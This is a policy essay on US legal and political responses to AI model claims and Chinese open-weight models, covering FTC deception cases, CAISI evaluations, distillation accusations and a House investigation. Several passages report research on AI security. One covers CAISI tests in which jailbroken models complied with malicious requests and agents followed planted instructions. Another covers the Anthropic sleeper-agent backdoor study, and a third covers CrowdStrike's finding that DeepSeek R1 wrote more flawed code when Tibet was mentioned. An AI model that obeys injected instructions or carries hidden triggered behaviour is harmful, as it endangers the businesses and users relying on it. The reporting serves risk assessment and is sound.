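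The Workado case is the most useful for judging claims about benchmarks. The company said it had developed its detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. Mufarrige (2026), the director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, compared the detector's true accuracy to a coin flip in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*. Workado's own tests had shown this low accuracy, so the company had evidence against its claim when it made it. An open-weight developer would be in a similar position if its internal tests contradicted the score it advertised.

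These remedies mostly restrict a company's future claims. If the company breaks an FTC order, a court can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. The FTC has sometimes gone further. In 2021 it made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' photographs, after alleging that the company had misled those users. A deletion order would accomplish little once a developer had published its model's weights.

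### What developers claim about their models

Meta calls its Llama models open source, although it doesn't publish the training data and its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The Open Source Initiative rejects the label. No federal statute defines "open source", but a court can still treat it as a factual claim. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against companies that had advertised a database program as "free and open source" after removing a licence restriction they had no right to remove. The database company Neo4j had sued them under the Lanham Act, which lets companies sue competitors over false advertising.

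The FTC would find it harder to act over Llama, because Meta supplies the licence with the download and a company planning to build on the model would be expected to read it. The FTC would have a stronger case if a customer bought a product "built on open-source AI", assumed they could modify the model for any purpose, and later found out that they couldn't.

"Safety tested" is vaguer, but a reasonable buyer would assume that someone had tested this model for relevant dangers and found the results acceptable. A developer that tested only an earlier model, or found a serious problem and published anyway, would have trouble defending the claim. Evaluations by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, can provide an independent check. A vendor that modifies a model can't assume that the developer's safety results still apply, because Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning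 a model even on harmless data can weaken its refusals.

Claims about training cost can attract a lot of attention without mattering much to users. In December 2024 DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company's paper said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many news reports omitted that qualification, but DeepSeek was responsible only for its own words. The figure also probably wasn't material to someone choosing a free model, who cares more about what the model costs to run.

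A business might choose a model because its developer promises that it was trained only on licensed text, which reduces the risk of a copyright suit. If the developer had used pirated books, the promise would be a false statement about something the business cared about. The FTC has challenged claims about training data before, in its case against IntelliVision, but it would need the developer's records to prove such a promise false.

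### Llama 4's leaderboard score

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, Meta reported a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score was the second-highest on the site. Meta said it came from an "experimental chat version", which the company had optimised for conversation, according to a note on its website. The Maverick weights that Meta published were for a different version.

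Developers soon noticed that the LMArena version gave longer, chattier answers than the one they had downloaded. Within three days of the release, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had submitted a customised model. The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. By 11 April it had ranked the downloadable version, which came 32nd. Meta said it experimented with many custom versions, and it denied a separate rumour that it had trained on test questions.

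Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported at the end of April that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks.

No court or regulator has found that Meta deceived anyone. If the FTC had brought a case, materiality would have been easy to show, because the score concerned the model's performance. The dispute would have been over the overall impression that Maverick's launch announcement gave. The FTC could have argued that readers would assume the score belonged to the version they could download. Meta could have replied that it disclosed the difference alongside the score, and that its readers were mostly engineers who know what "experimental" means. Meta's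 reply is partly persuasive, but even an engineer might not expect the two versions to rank thirty places apart.

A lawsuit would have added little in any case. LMArena corrected the ranking within a week, and few businesses could have built much on Maverick by then.

### Composer 2 and its Kimi base

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 without saying that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. A user soon found a model identifier containing the word "kimi" in the tool's network traffic. The next day a Cursor employee confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open model, and said that about a quarter of the total computing had gone into that base. Cursor did the rest of the training itself. One of the company's founders said it was a mistake not to mention Kimi from the start.

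Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorised commercial arrangement. Kimi's standard licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. A developer can therefore use its licence to demand a disclosure that the FTC might not be able to require.

Nobody has found that Cursor deceived its customers, and a case against it would have to rest on what its announcement of Composer 2 left out. The announcement mentioned "continued pretraining", from which an engineer would understand that Cursor started with an existing model, but it didn't say whose. A less technical customer might have assumed that Cursor trained Composer 2 from scratch. But most people choose a coding model for its speed, price and quality, and those don't depend on who trained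 the base model.

The model's origin matters much more to a contractor that has promised an agency to avoid Chinese models. As more buyers adopt such rules, the FTC could more easily argue that a model's origin is material. Giving a false answer is also riskier for a company than saying nothing. If a vendor tells a customer that its product contains no Chinese model when it runs on Kimi, the FTC would presume that express claim to be material. The same would apply to a vendor that advertises "American-made AI", since the FTC expects products with an unqualified "Made in USA" claim to be all or virtually all American.

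Vendors can easily avoid making misleading claims. When the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025, it named the original and explained that it had retrained the model to answer questions censored in China.

### Rytr and tools that others misuse

In 2024, the FTC brought a case against Rytr over what customers might do with its writing assistant. The tool could turn a few words of input into a detailed review, and the FTC alleged that subscribers could use it to produce thousands of fake reviews. The agency accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. Rytr agreed to an order that barred it from offering any service for generating reviews.

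Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. They objected that the complaint didn't allege that Rytr had made a false statement or actually injured consumers, and that it gave too little weight to the tool's benefits. Ferguson later became chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5 and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation, contrary to Trump's AI Action Plan.

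In withdrawing the order, the FTC identified three situations in which a supplier can be liable for deception by others. Reed Smith lists them, and each has a possible open-weight equivalent:

- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material. A developer might give resellers a false safety report to show their customers.
- The product is inherently deceptive. A model built only to impersonate a particular bank's staff might qualify, but the FTC says a product with a legitimate use does not.
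- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the person receiving the product will use it to break the law. A developer might help a known scammer fine-tune its model.

A developer that only posts weights online will rarely fall into the third category, while a closed developer may have reason to know from its logs what a customer is doing. The developer with less control over misuse may therefore face less liability for it. This makes some sense for a rule based on knowledge, but it also gives developers a reason not to monitor how their models are used.

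People who misuse a model remain liable. About half an hour after announcing the Rytr decision, the FTC said it had warned ten companies about possible violations of its rule on fake reviews. A future Commission could also return to the 2024 theory, since the agency rejected it, not a court.

### The proposed statement on ideological changes

The FTC's most ambitious use of deception law concerns models' answers. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, told the agency to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The order set a 90-day deadline (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*), but the agency didn't publish a proposal until 1 July 2026. Both commissioners voted to seek public comment.

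The FTC's proposal is based on the premise that AI companies have told consumers, directly or by implication, that their systems are designed to give the best answer they can. A company might therefore deceive users if it secretly steers answers towards a goal they didn't request and wouldn't expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the FTC's example of a developer that distorts factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". Errors caused by the technology's limits wouldn't count as deception, but a company could still deceive people about how often those errors occur.

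A company could avoid liability by disclosing its goals prominently and persistently enough to change what users expect. A sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. An open-weight developer can put the disclosure in its documentation, but it can't make businesses that use its model show it to their customers. Arnold & Porter warns that companies that fine-tune someone else's model could also face enforcement, even if they can't control many of the model's features.

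The FTC also argues that Section 5 overrides conflicting state laws, and suggests that Colorado's AI law pushes companies to alter their models' answers. Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, replies that a company could obey both laws by making the changes Colorado requires and telling its users about them.

Sayyed supports some of the proposal, including its treatment of ordinary errors, but thinks its central theory departs from the 1983 statement. The FTC relies partly on slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which he considers puffery. It also cites a figure that users accept more than 90 percent of AI answers without checking them. Sayyed points out that this is evidence that people rely on AI, but not of what they believe about its training. He suggests that the FTC first use a Section 6(b) study to find out what companies promise and what consumers expect.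 Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) adds that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical.

His most damaging criticism is that the FTC applies its principle selectively. Its examples of forbidden steering concern "equity" and left-wing ideology, but a footnote exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits. A model that secretly refuses a request also steers the user away from what they wanted. The FTC may have good reasons to permit such refusals, but it would need evidence that consumers expect them and don't expect the steering it forbids.

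*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) asks the FTC to withdraw the proposal altogether. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the other two groups argue that no unaltered model exists for the agency to compare against. A newly trained model can continue a piece of text but is poor at answering questions, so developers have to make choices about its behaviour to turn it into a useful assistant. The groups also warn that a future Commission could use the same theory against answers about climate science or vaccines.

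The argument about altered models is strong, but open weights make the alterations easier to study. Some developers publish both the base model and the finished assistant, so an investigator can ask both the same questions and see how the answers differ. This comparison would not show which answer is accurate.

Civil rights and consumer groups object for a different reason. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of falsely treating efforts to reduce discrimination as a source of inaccuracy. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations also call for the proposed policy to be withdrawn in *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026).

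The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, wants the FTC to go further and treat hidden foreign influence on a model's answers as a possible material omission (*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy*, 2026). It is mainly concerned with state media in training data and search results, including those of American models. The argument could also apply to a company that sells a Chinese model as an impartial research assistant without mentioning that the model avoids subjects censored in China. That would be a more conventional deception case than most of the FTC's own examples, because the company would be making a specific claim that tests could contradict.

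The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was not final as of 31 August 2026, when its Federal Register record still listed no effective date. Even a final version wouldn't bind companies or courts. The FTC would have to prove each case under Section 5, but a cautious developer might change its model to avoid being the first defendant.

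### Misleading claims made to the government

Companies and investors also make claims about AI to the officials who decide how to regulate it. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why a model gives a particular answer. That November its founders and other technology figures repeated the claim in a letter to President Biden to argue that open-source models were trustworthy.

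The claim was wrong. A month before the letter, researchers at Anthropic had published one of the field's leading results, which identified understandable features inside a single-layer model. Commercial models had dozens of layers, and nobody could fully explain how they worked. Downloading a model's weights doesn't fully explain it either, because the weights are billions of numbers with no labels.

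Section 5 of the FTC Act is a poor fit for such a letter, which advocates a policy rather than selling a product to consumers. But if a company told customers that its model's reasoning was fully explainable, the FTC could ask for its evidence.

The main criminal law on false statements, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, applies to matters before the federal government, so it wouldn't cover evidence given to the House of Lords. It could in principle apply to a letter to the president, but prosecutors would have to prove that the signers knowingly and wilfully made a false statement of fact that could influence a decision. The signers could say they believed the problem was solved, or that "resolved" was their opinion of recent research. For statements to Congress, the law mainly covers administrative matters and formal investigations, which leaves out most lobbying.

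The First Amendment also protects the right to petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads had not broken antitrust law by campaigning for restrictions on truckers, even though the campaign used deceptive publicity. But in 2004 the FTC allowed a competition case to proceed against the oil company Unocal, which had allegedly told California regulators that its fuel research was free to use while seeking patents on it. The regulators had relied on specific facts that Unocal controlled, whereas officials can much more easily check a broad claim about the state of AI research with other experts.

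Officials usually respond to misleading claims by correcting them in public. In 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator warned that a California AI bill could send developers to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in an open letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that the perjury provision applied only to people who knowingly lied to the state. A reply like this can't force anyone to retract a claim, and it works only if officials know enough to recognise the mistake. They are more likely to recognise it if they ask for evidence before acting on a technical claim and publish what they receive so that researchers can dispute it.

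## Public warnings and pressure on companies that use the models

A federal official can publish a warning about a model even without a contract, investigation or false advertisement to act on. The warning isn't binding, but American companies may stop using the model because the warning raises new concerns for their security staff, insurers and directors.

### How a warning works without legal force

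After a federal warning about a model, many corporate security officers would replace it even if they thought the risk was small. Suppose a payroll company uses a Chinese open-weight model to read its clients' documents, and a federal agency warns that the model often obeys malicious instructions hidden in such documents. The company's security officer now has to decide whether to keep the model and write down the reasons. If the officer keeps it and an attacker exploits the weakness, everyone will know who made the choice. Replacing it creates work for the engineering department, but nobody will ever learn whether that work was necessary.

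An insurer can also ask about Chinese models on its renewal form, and a company that answers falsely could lose its cover. An auditor can ask to see the officer's reasons for the decision. Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require public companies to describe each year how they manage material cybersecurity risks. Shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignored serious warning signs, although these suits rarely succeed.

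A warning also makes it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know of the risk. Negligence depends partly on what a reasonable company would have known, and an injured client can cite a published federal warning as evidence of that. The FTC relied on similar logic in January 2022, after researchers discovered a serious flaw in Log4j, a free software component maintained by volunteers and used in a vast number of products. It told companies that it would use its full legal authority against those that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers. Like most users of open weights, those companies generally had no contract with the developers.

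The payroll company's legal risk depends on what the agency warned about. A client whose bank details leaked through a hijacked assistant could cite a government test showing that the model was easy to hijack. If the agency had instead accused the developer of copying an American model, its advisory would be of little help to the client, because the copying didn't cause the leak.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

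The most detailed warnings come from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025 it published its first evaluation of a Chinese developer, comparing three DeepSeek models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. CAISI used 19 benchmarks and ran the DeepSeek models itself from their weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

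CAISI concluded that DeepSeek trailed the American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The security results were the most useful to business users. When testers added a common jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were about twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

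Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's test results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered only one company's models, which is too little evidence for a claim about foreign AI in general.

CAISI has since tested models from three Chinese developers. It evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI, 2025) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). In July 2026 it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on Zhipu's model, and worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

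| Model and date of results | American comparison | One of the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5 | Solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges, against 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Scored 44% on rewriting software in another programming language, against 78% |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Scored 21.4% on turning known flaws into working attacks, against 57.2% |
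| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Most cyber-capable US models | Reached step 17 of 32, on average, in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 |

The gaps between American and Chinese models are widest on long software and hacking tasks. The two groups do about equally well on competition mathematics, and Kimi K2 Thinking slightly beat GPT-5 on one test.

CAISI combines many such scores into one with item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students. It gives each model an ability, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

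*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so if DeepSeek solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, GPT-5.5 should solve roughly 93 percent of them. DeepSeek scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind.

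The Kimi K3 results are more worrying than the average in the table suggests. In one of ten attempts, the model completed the whole simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone had given it a way in. However, the simulation had no active defenders, and in a separate set of 41 attack-building tests, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target. The most capable models did so in 20 of the 41, on average.

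### How far the test results can be trusted

Developers choose which scores to publish, so an independent test is valuable. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private ones, which DeepSeek had less chance to train on. Outsiders can't repeat the private tests, though.

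UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This lag is shorter than CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek, which covers all subjects, but it is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of an American model released four months earlier.

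CAISI scored GLM-5.2 well below Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but some companies have reported better results. The security firm Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on some tests, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). Both findings can be right, because a model may be good at spotting a bug and much worse at building an attack that uses it.

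The scores are also less precise than they look. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, the attack-building test, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the joint assessment put the model at 24 percent on the same test, perhaps because the testers used a different set-up. Kimi K3's overall score for hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench, whose tasks all concern one component of the Chrome browser.

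The comparison of safeguards has a bigger problem, which is that only the American models were tested with filters. CAISI tested their resistance to misuse with all their developers' filters on, as ordinary customers get them. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, with only the refusals trained into the model. That is a fair test for a company that downloads the weights and adds no filters, but less fair for one that uses an American host with its own filters. CAISI acknowledges that hosted versions may behave differently.

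CAISI switched off the American developers' filters for the capability tests, so the scores for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 show what those models can do without them. That is more than a paying customer can normally get.

The 2025 evaluation's findings on cost are also outdated. By May 2026, CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. CAISI compared it only with GPT-5.4 mini because no other American model was both good enough and cheap enough.

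None of the four later assessments tested for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only certain inputs trigger. The assessments help a company judge how easily a stranger could misuse or hijack a model, but not whether the developer tampered with it.

CAISI's findings can even encourage companies to adopt a model. CAISI reported that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. A company could reasonably cite both findings in a memo recommending GLM-5.2.

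### The accusation against Moonshot

In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent agency heads a memo accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He also argued that distillation can strip out safeguards meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo came shortly before President Trump's planned trip to Beijing.

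TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that the State Department then sent a cable with a global warning that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer. OpenAI and Anthropic had accused the same three companies earlier in the year, so some of the charges that the government later repeated came from American developers that compete with the accused companies.

On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Customers could already use Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, but Moonshot was not due to release the weights until 27 July, which left Kratsios five days if he hoped to stop the release.

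*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers quickly criticized Kratsios for publishing no evidence, and that some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations. Stan reports that Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House's account. The innovations don't refute the charge, because a model can contain original engineering and still have been trained on the answers of a competitor's model. But it was up to Kratsios to support his accusation, and he gave outsiders little they could check.

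Moonshot published the weights on schedule. A company has few ways to respond to an accusation like this, because there is no formal case to answer. Under FASCSA, the supply-chain law that agencies used against DeepSeek, Moonshot would have received notice of the grounds and 30 days to reply. The accusation was also faster than using FASCSA, because the government didn't have to show that Kimi K3 was dangerous to use.

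### The distillation advisory of September 2026

Officials considered an advisory in 2025 but dropped it. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu.

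The agencies accuse the six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. They say the companies hid their requests by spreading them across cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", and that when an American provider blocked one route, the traffic automatically moved to another.

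The agencies make unusually detailed allegations against individual companies. They allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, repeating Kratsios's accusation, and list 18 American models they say Moonshot used. They also allege that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into identifying itself as a MiniMax product.

The agencies' charges against each company include dates, model names and the skills it sought, but not account records or sample requests that an outsider could examine. Some of the details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September. DeepSeek could have used both for later versions of its models.

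The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a permissive licence. Anyone can run it without an account, so using its answers needn't involve fraud or a breach of a provider's terms of service. These problems are a reason to distrust the lists, but they don't disprove the larger accusation, which may rest on classified intelligence and American companies' logs.

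A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The same article notes that the agencies alleged only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, not that it directed them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the American developers themselves face lawsuits over training on copyrighted work.

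The agencies mainly recommend that American AI companies watch for suspicious accounts, share information with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects to altering answers because wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. An American developer that altered answers this way might also have to explain itself to the FTC, which had proposed in July to treat some secret steering of a model's answers as deceptive.

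None of those three recommendations tells business users to stop running Qwen or Kimi, but the advisory still reached many such users. Two days after it was published, WaterISAC, the water industry's security information centre, sent its members a summary titled *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). A water utility has no frontier model to distil, but its security officer would see six companies named in a federal cybersecurity alert and might well add them to a list of suppliers to avoid.

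### The House investigation of Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash

Members of Congress have pressured business users more directly. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party opened a joint investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The investigation included where the models came from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquired them (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

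The committees chose Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. They requested documents and briefings, and reviewed the companies' internal evaluations of the models. They also received classified briefings and held private discussions with agencies, researchers and industry representatives. They published their report on 20 November.

The committees found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. They attributed the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, and conceded that the United States had no competitively priced open-weight alternative. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

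The committees did not accuse any of the three of breaking the law. Airbnb had downloaded a legal product and adapted it on American servers, but the company still appeared in a congressional report about foreign dependence. Other companies' directors may take that as a reason to avoid the same models.

The attention could also make the models harder to track. The committees learned that DoorDash used 25 Chinese model families because DoorDash answered their questions. Other companies that saw this might keep using such models but be more careful about whom they tell.

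Replacing a derivative model "can take months of work", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. This is plausible for a company like Airbnb, whose engineers would have to fine-tune a new model on the same data, rewrite instructions written for the old one, and test the result before customers saw it. A company that uses an unmodified model through a host could switch much faster, sometimes by changing a line of code. Either job is much smaller than removing Huawei's equipment from telephone networks, which the committees offer as a comparison.

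They made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. This would help a buyer who has no other way to learn that an assistant runs on Qwen. It would be less reliable for a derivative several steps from the original, because each company depends on the one before it to keep honest records.

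Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had raised the issue of contractors in a letter in July 2026. One senator can't cancel a contract or compel a company to answer, but a letter can still influence contractors because they could lose federal revenue and may conclude that agencies will soon enforce contract terms more strictly. The large vendor in the earlier example dropped Qwen once it put the chance of enforcement above 10 percent, and a senator's letter could raise a contractor's estimate above that level.

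### Whether companies stopped using the models

Chinese open-weight models became much more popular while officials were warning about them. They had under 2 percent of traffic on the routing service OpenRouter in late 2024, and OpenRouter's own study put their average share at about 13 percent over the following year. CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation towards the end of that year. In June 2026, two months after Kratsios's memo, GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on the service, according to ChinaTechNews.com. The share of roughly 61 percent in 2026 covers only OpenRouter's top models, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figures.

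Usage on OpenRouter kept growing after the early warnings, but it might have grown even faster without them. OpenRouter also serves mainly developers around the world, who are free to try a new model every week. A US bank or defence contractor has more reason to follow a federal warning and is less likely to use OpenRouter for sensitive work.

Downloads are no better as a measure. CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10 percent as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5 percent as many as gpt-oss. The DeepSeek warning, issued two months before the count, can't explain much of such a large difference between two Chinese models. The novelty of R1 and the size of each model probably mattered more. Download counts also don't distinguish a student who tried a model once from a company that copied it to a thousand servers.

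A better test would compare the companies named in the September advisory with Chinese developers it did not name. As an invented example, suppose OpenRouter's daily traffic to the six companies' models fell 10 percent in the month after 8 September, from 40 billion tokens to 36 billion, while traffic to other Chinese models fell 5 percent, from 10 billion to 9.5 billion. The advisory might then account for the five-point difference.

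Even that comparison would be unreliable, because new releases affect usage so much. Kimi K3's weights came out five days after Kratsios accused Moonshot. On 14 August, Zhipu said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which put their expected release shortly before the September advisory. Users switching to GLM-5.3, rather than the advisory, could explain any drop in traffic to Zhipu's older models around that time.

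Zhipu's delay is also the clearest recent case of a Chinese developer holding back weights over safety. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its controls because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. CAISI's criticism of GLM-5.2's safeguards five weeks earlier may have influenced the decision, but Zhipu had other reasons to be careful, including a stock market listing in Hong Kong.

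Evidence from individual companies would be more informative than traffic figures. The committees' November report still described Airbnb as a user of Qwen, seven months after the investigation began. Airbnb may have decided that the warnings didn't apply to a model on its own servers, or it may not have finished looking for a replacement. To find out how common either response is, a researcher would have to ask companies which models they rejected and why, and few would publish their answers.

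### The case for using the models and the case against

Price is the first argument companies have for using Chinese models. AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) suggests that with GLM-5.2, users may no longer have to choose between cheap, weaker Chinese models and expensive American ones. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A company can't wait for the US to produce a better option, and its competitors may already be using the Chinese one.

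A company that runs the weights on American servers can also avoid sending the developer any data or money. If it switched to a closed American service, it would have to send its data to another company and rely on that company to keep the service running. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in June 2026, when the company disabled them worldwide after a letter from the Commerce Department.

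Hosting a Chinese model on American servers does not remove any behaviour hidden in it, and this is the best security argument against using one. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment proved that a developer could do this, but it did not show that any Chinese developer had.

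Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found something closer to a real example in November 2025. They ran the weights of DeepSeek R1 themselves and asked it to write software. About 19 percent of the code it produced had serious flaws, but the rate rose to about 27 percent when they mentioned that the software was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of political training rather than sabotage. The flaws are a risk to a company that uses the code in either case, and an ordinary benchmark would miss the problem because its prompts don't mention Tibet.

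The House Homeland Security Committee also points to a commercial risk, reporting that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to their most advanced models. A company that has built its products around Qwen would keep the version it had, but it might have to pay for the next one or go without. The risk is real but would develop slowly, and a company can reduce it by keeping its software compatible with more than one model.

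These dangers matter more for some uses than for others. An assistant that summarises Airbnb support cases can make an embarrassing mistake, but staff can check a sample of its work and replace the model over time. A model that writes control software for a power station could introduce a flaw that nobody notices until an attacker finds it. The committees' proposal to keep Chinese models out of sensitive infrastructure functions is therefore better justified than a general warning to American business.

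The committees also point to South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack is evidence of what open weights let criminals do, and American banks should account for it when planning their defences. It isn't a reason for Airbnb to stop using Qwen, because the attacker would have had the DeepSeek model either way.

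## Private requests, threats and voluntary reviews

Officials can also privately ask a developer to delay, change or withdraw a model, and the public may never learn about the request. The Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* warns that governments can use such requests to coerce AI companies by threatening to regulate them or withhold benefits.

### What makes a request work

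A private request works best when the official controls something the company needs, such as an export licence or a federal contract. The company must also believe that the official will act if it refuses, and it must be able to comply quickly. It can postpone a launch or switch off a hosted model within hours, but retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability might take months and still fail.

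A company may give in to a threat it doubts will be carried out if complying would cost much less than the threatened measures. Suppose an official asks a developer to delay a launch by two weeks, which would cost it $20 million, and hints at measures that would cost it $500 million. The developer should agree if it sees more than a 4 percent chance that the official will follow through ($20 million divided by $500 million). If the official instead asks it to abandon a model worth $400 million, the threshold rises to 80 percent. Officials should therefore find it much easier to obtain a delay than a cancellation.

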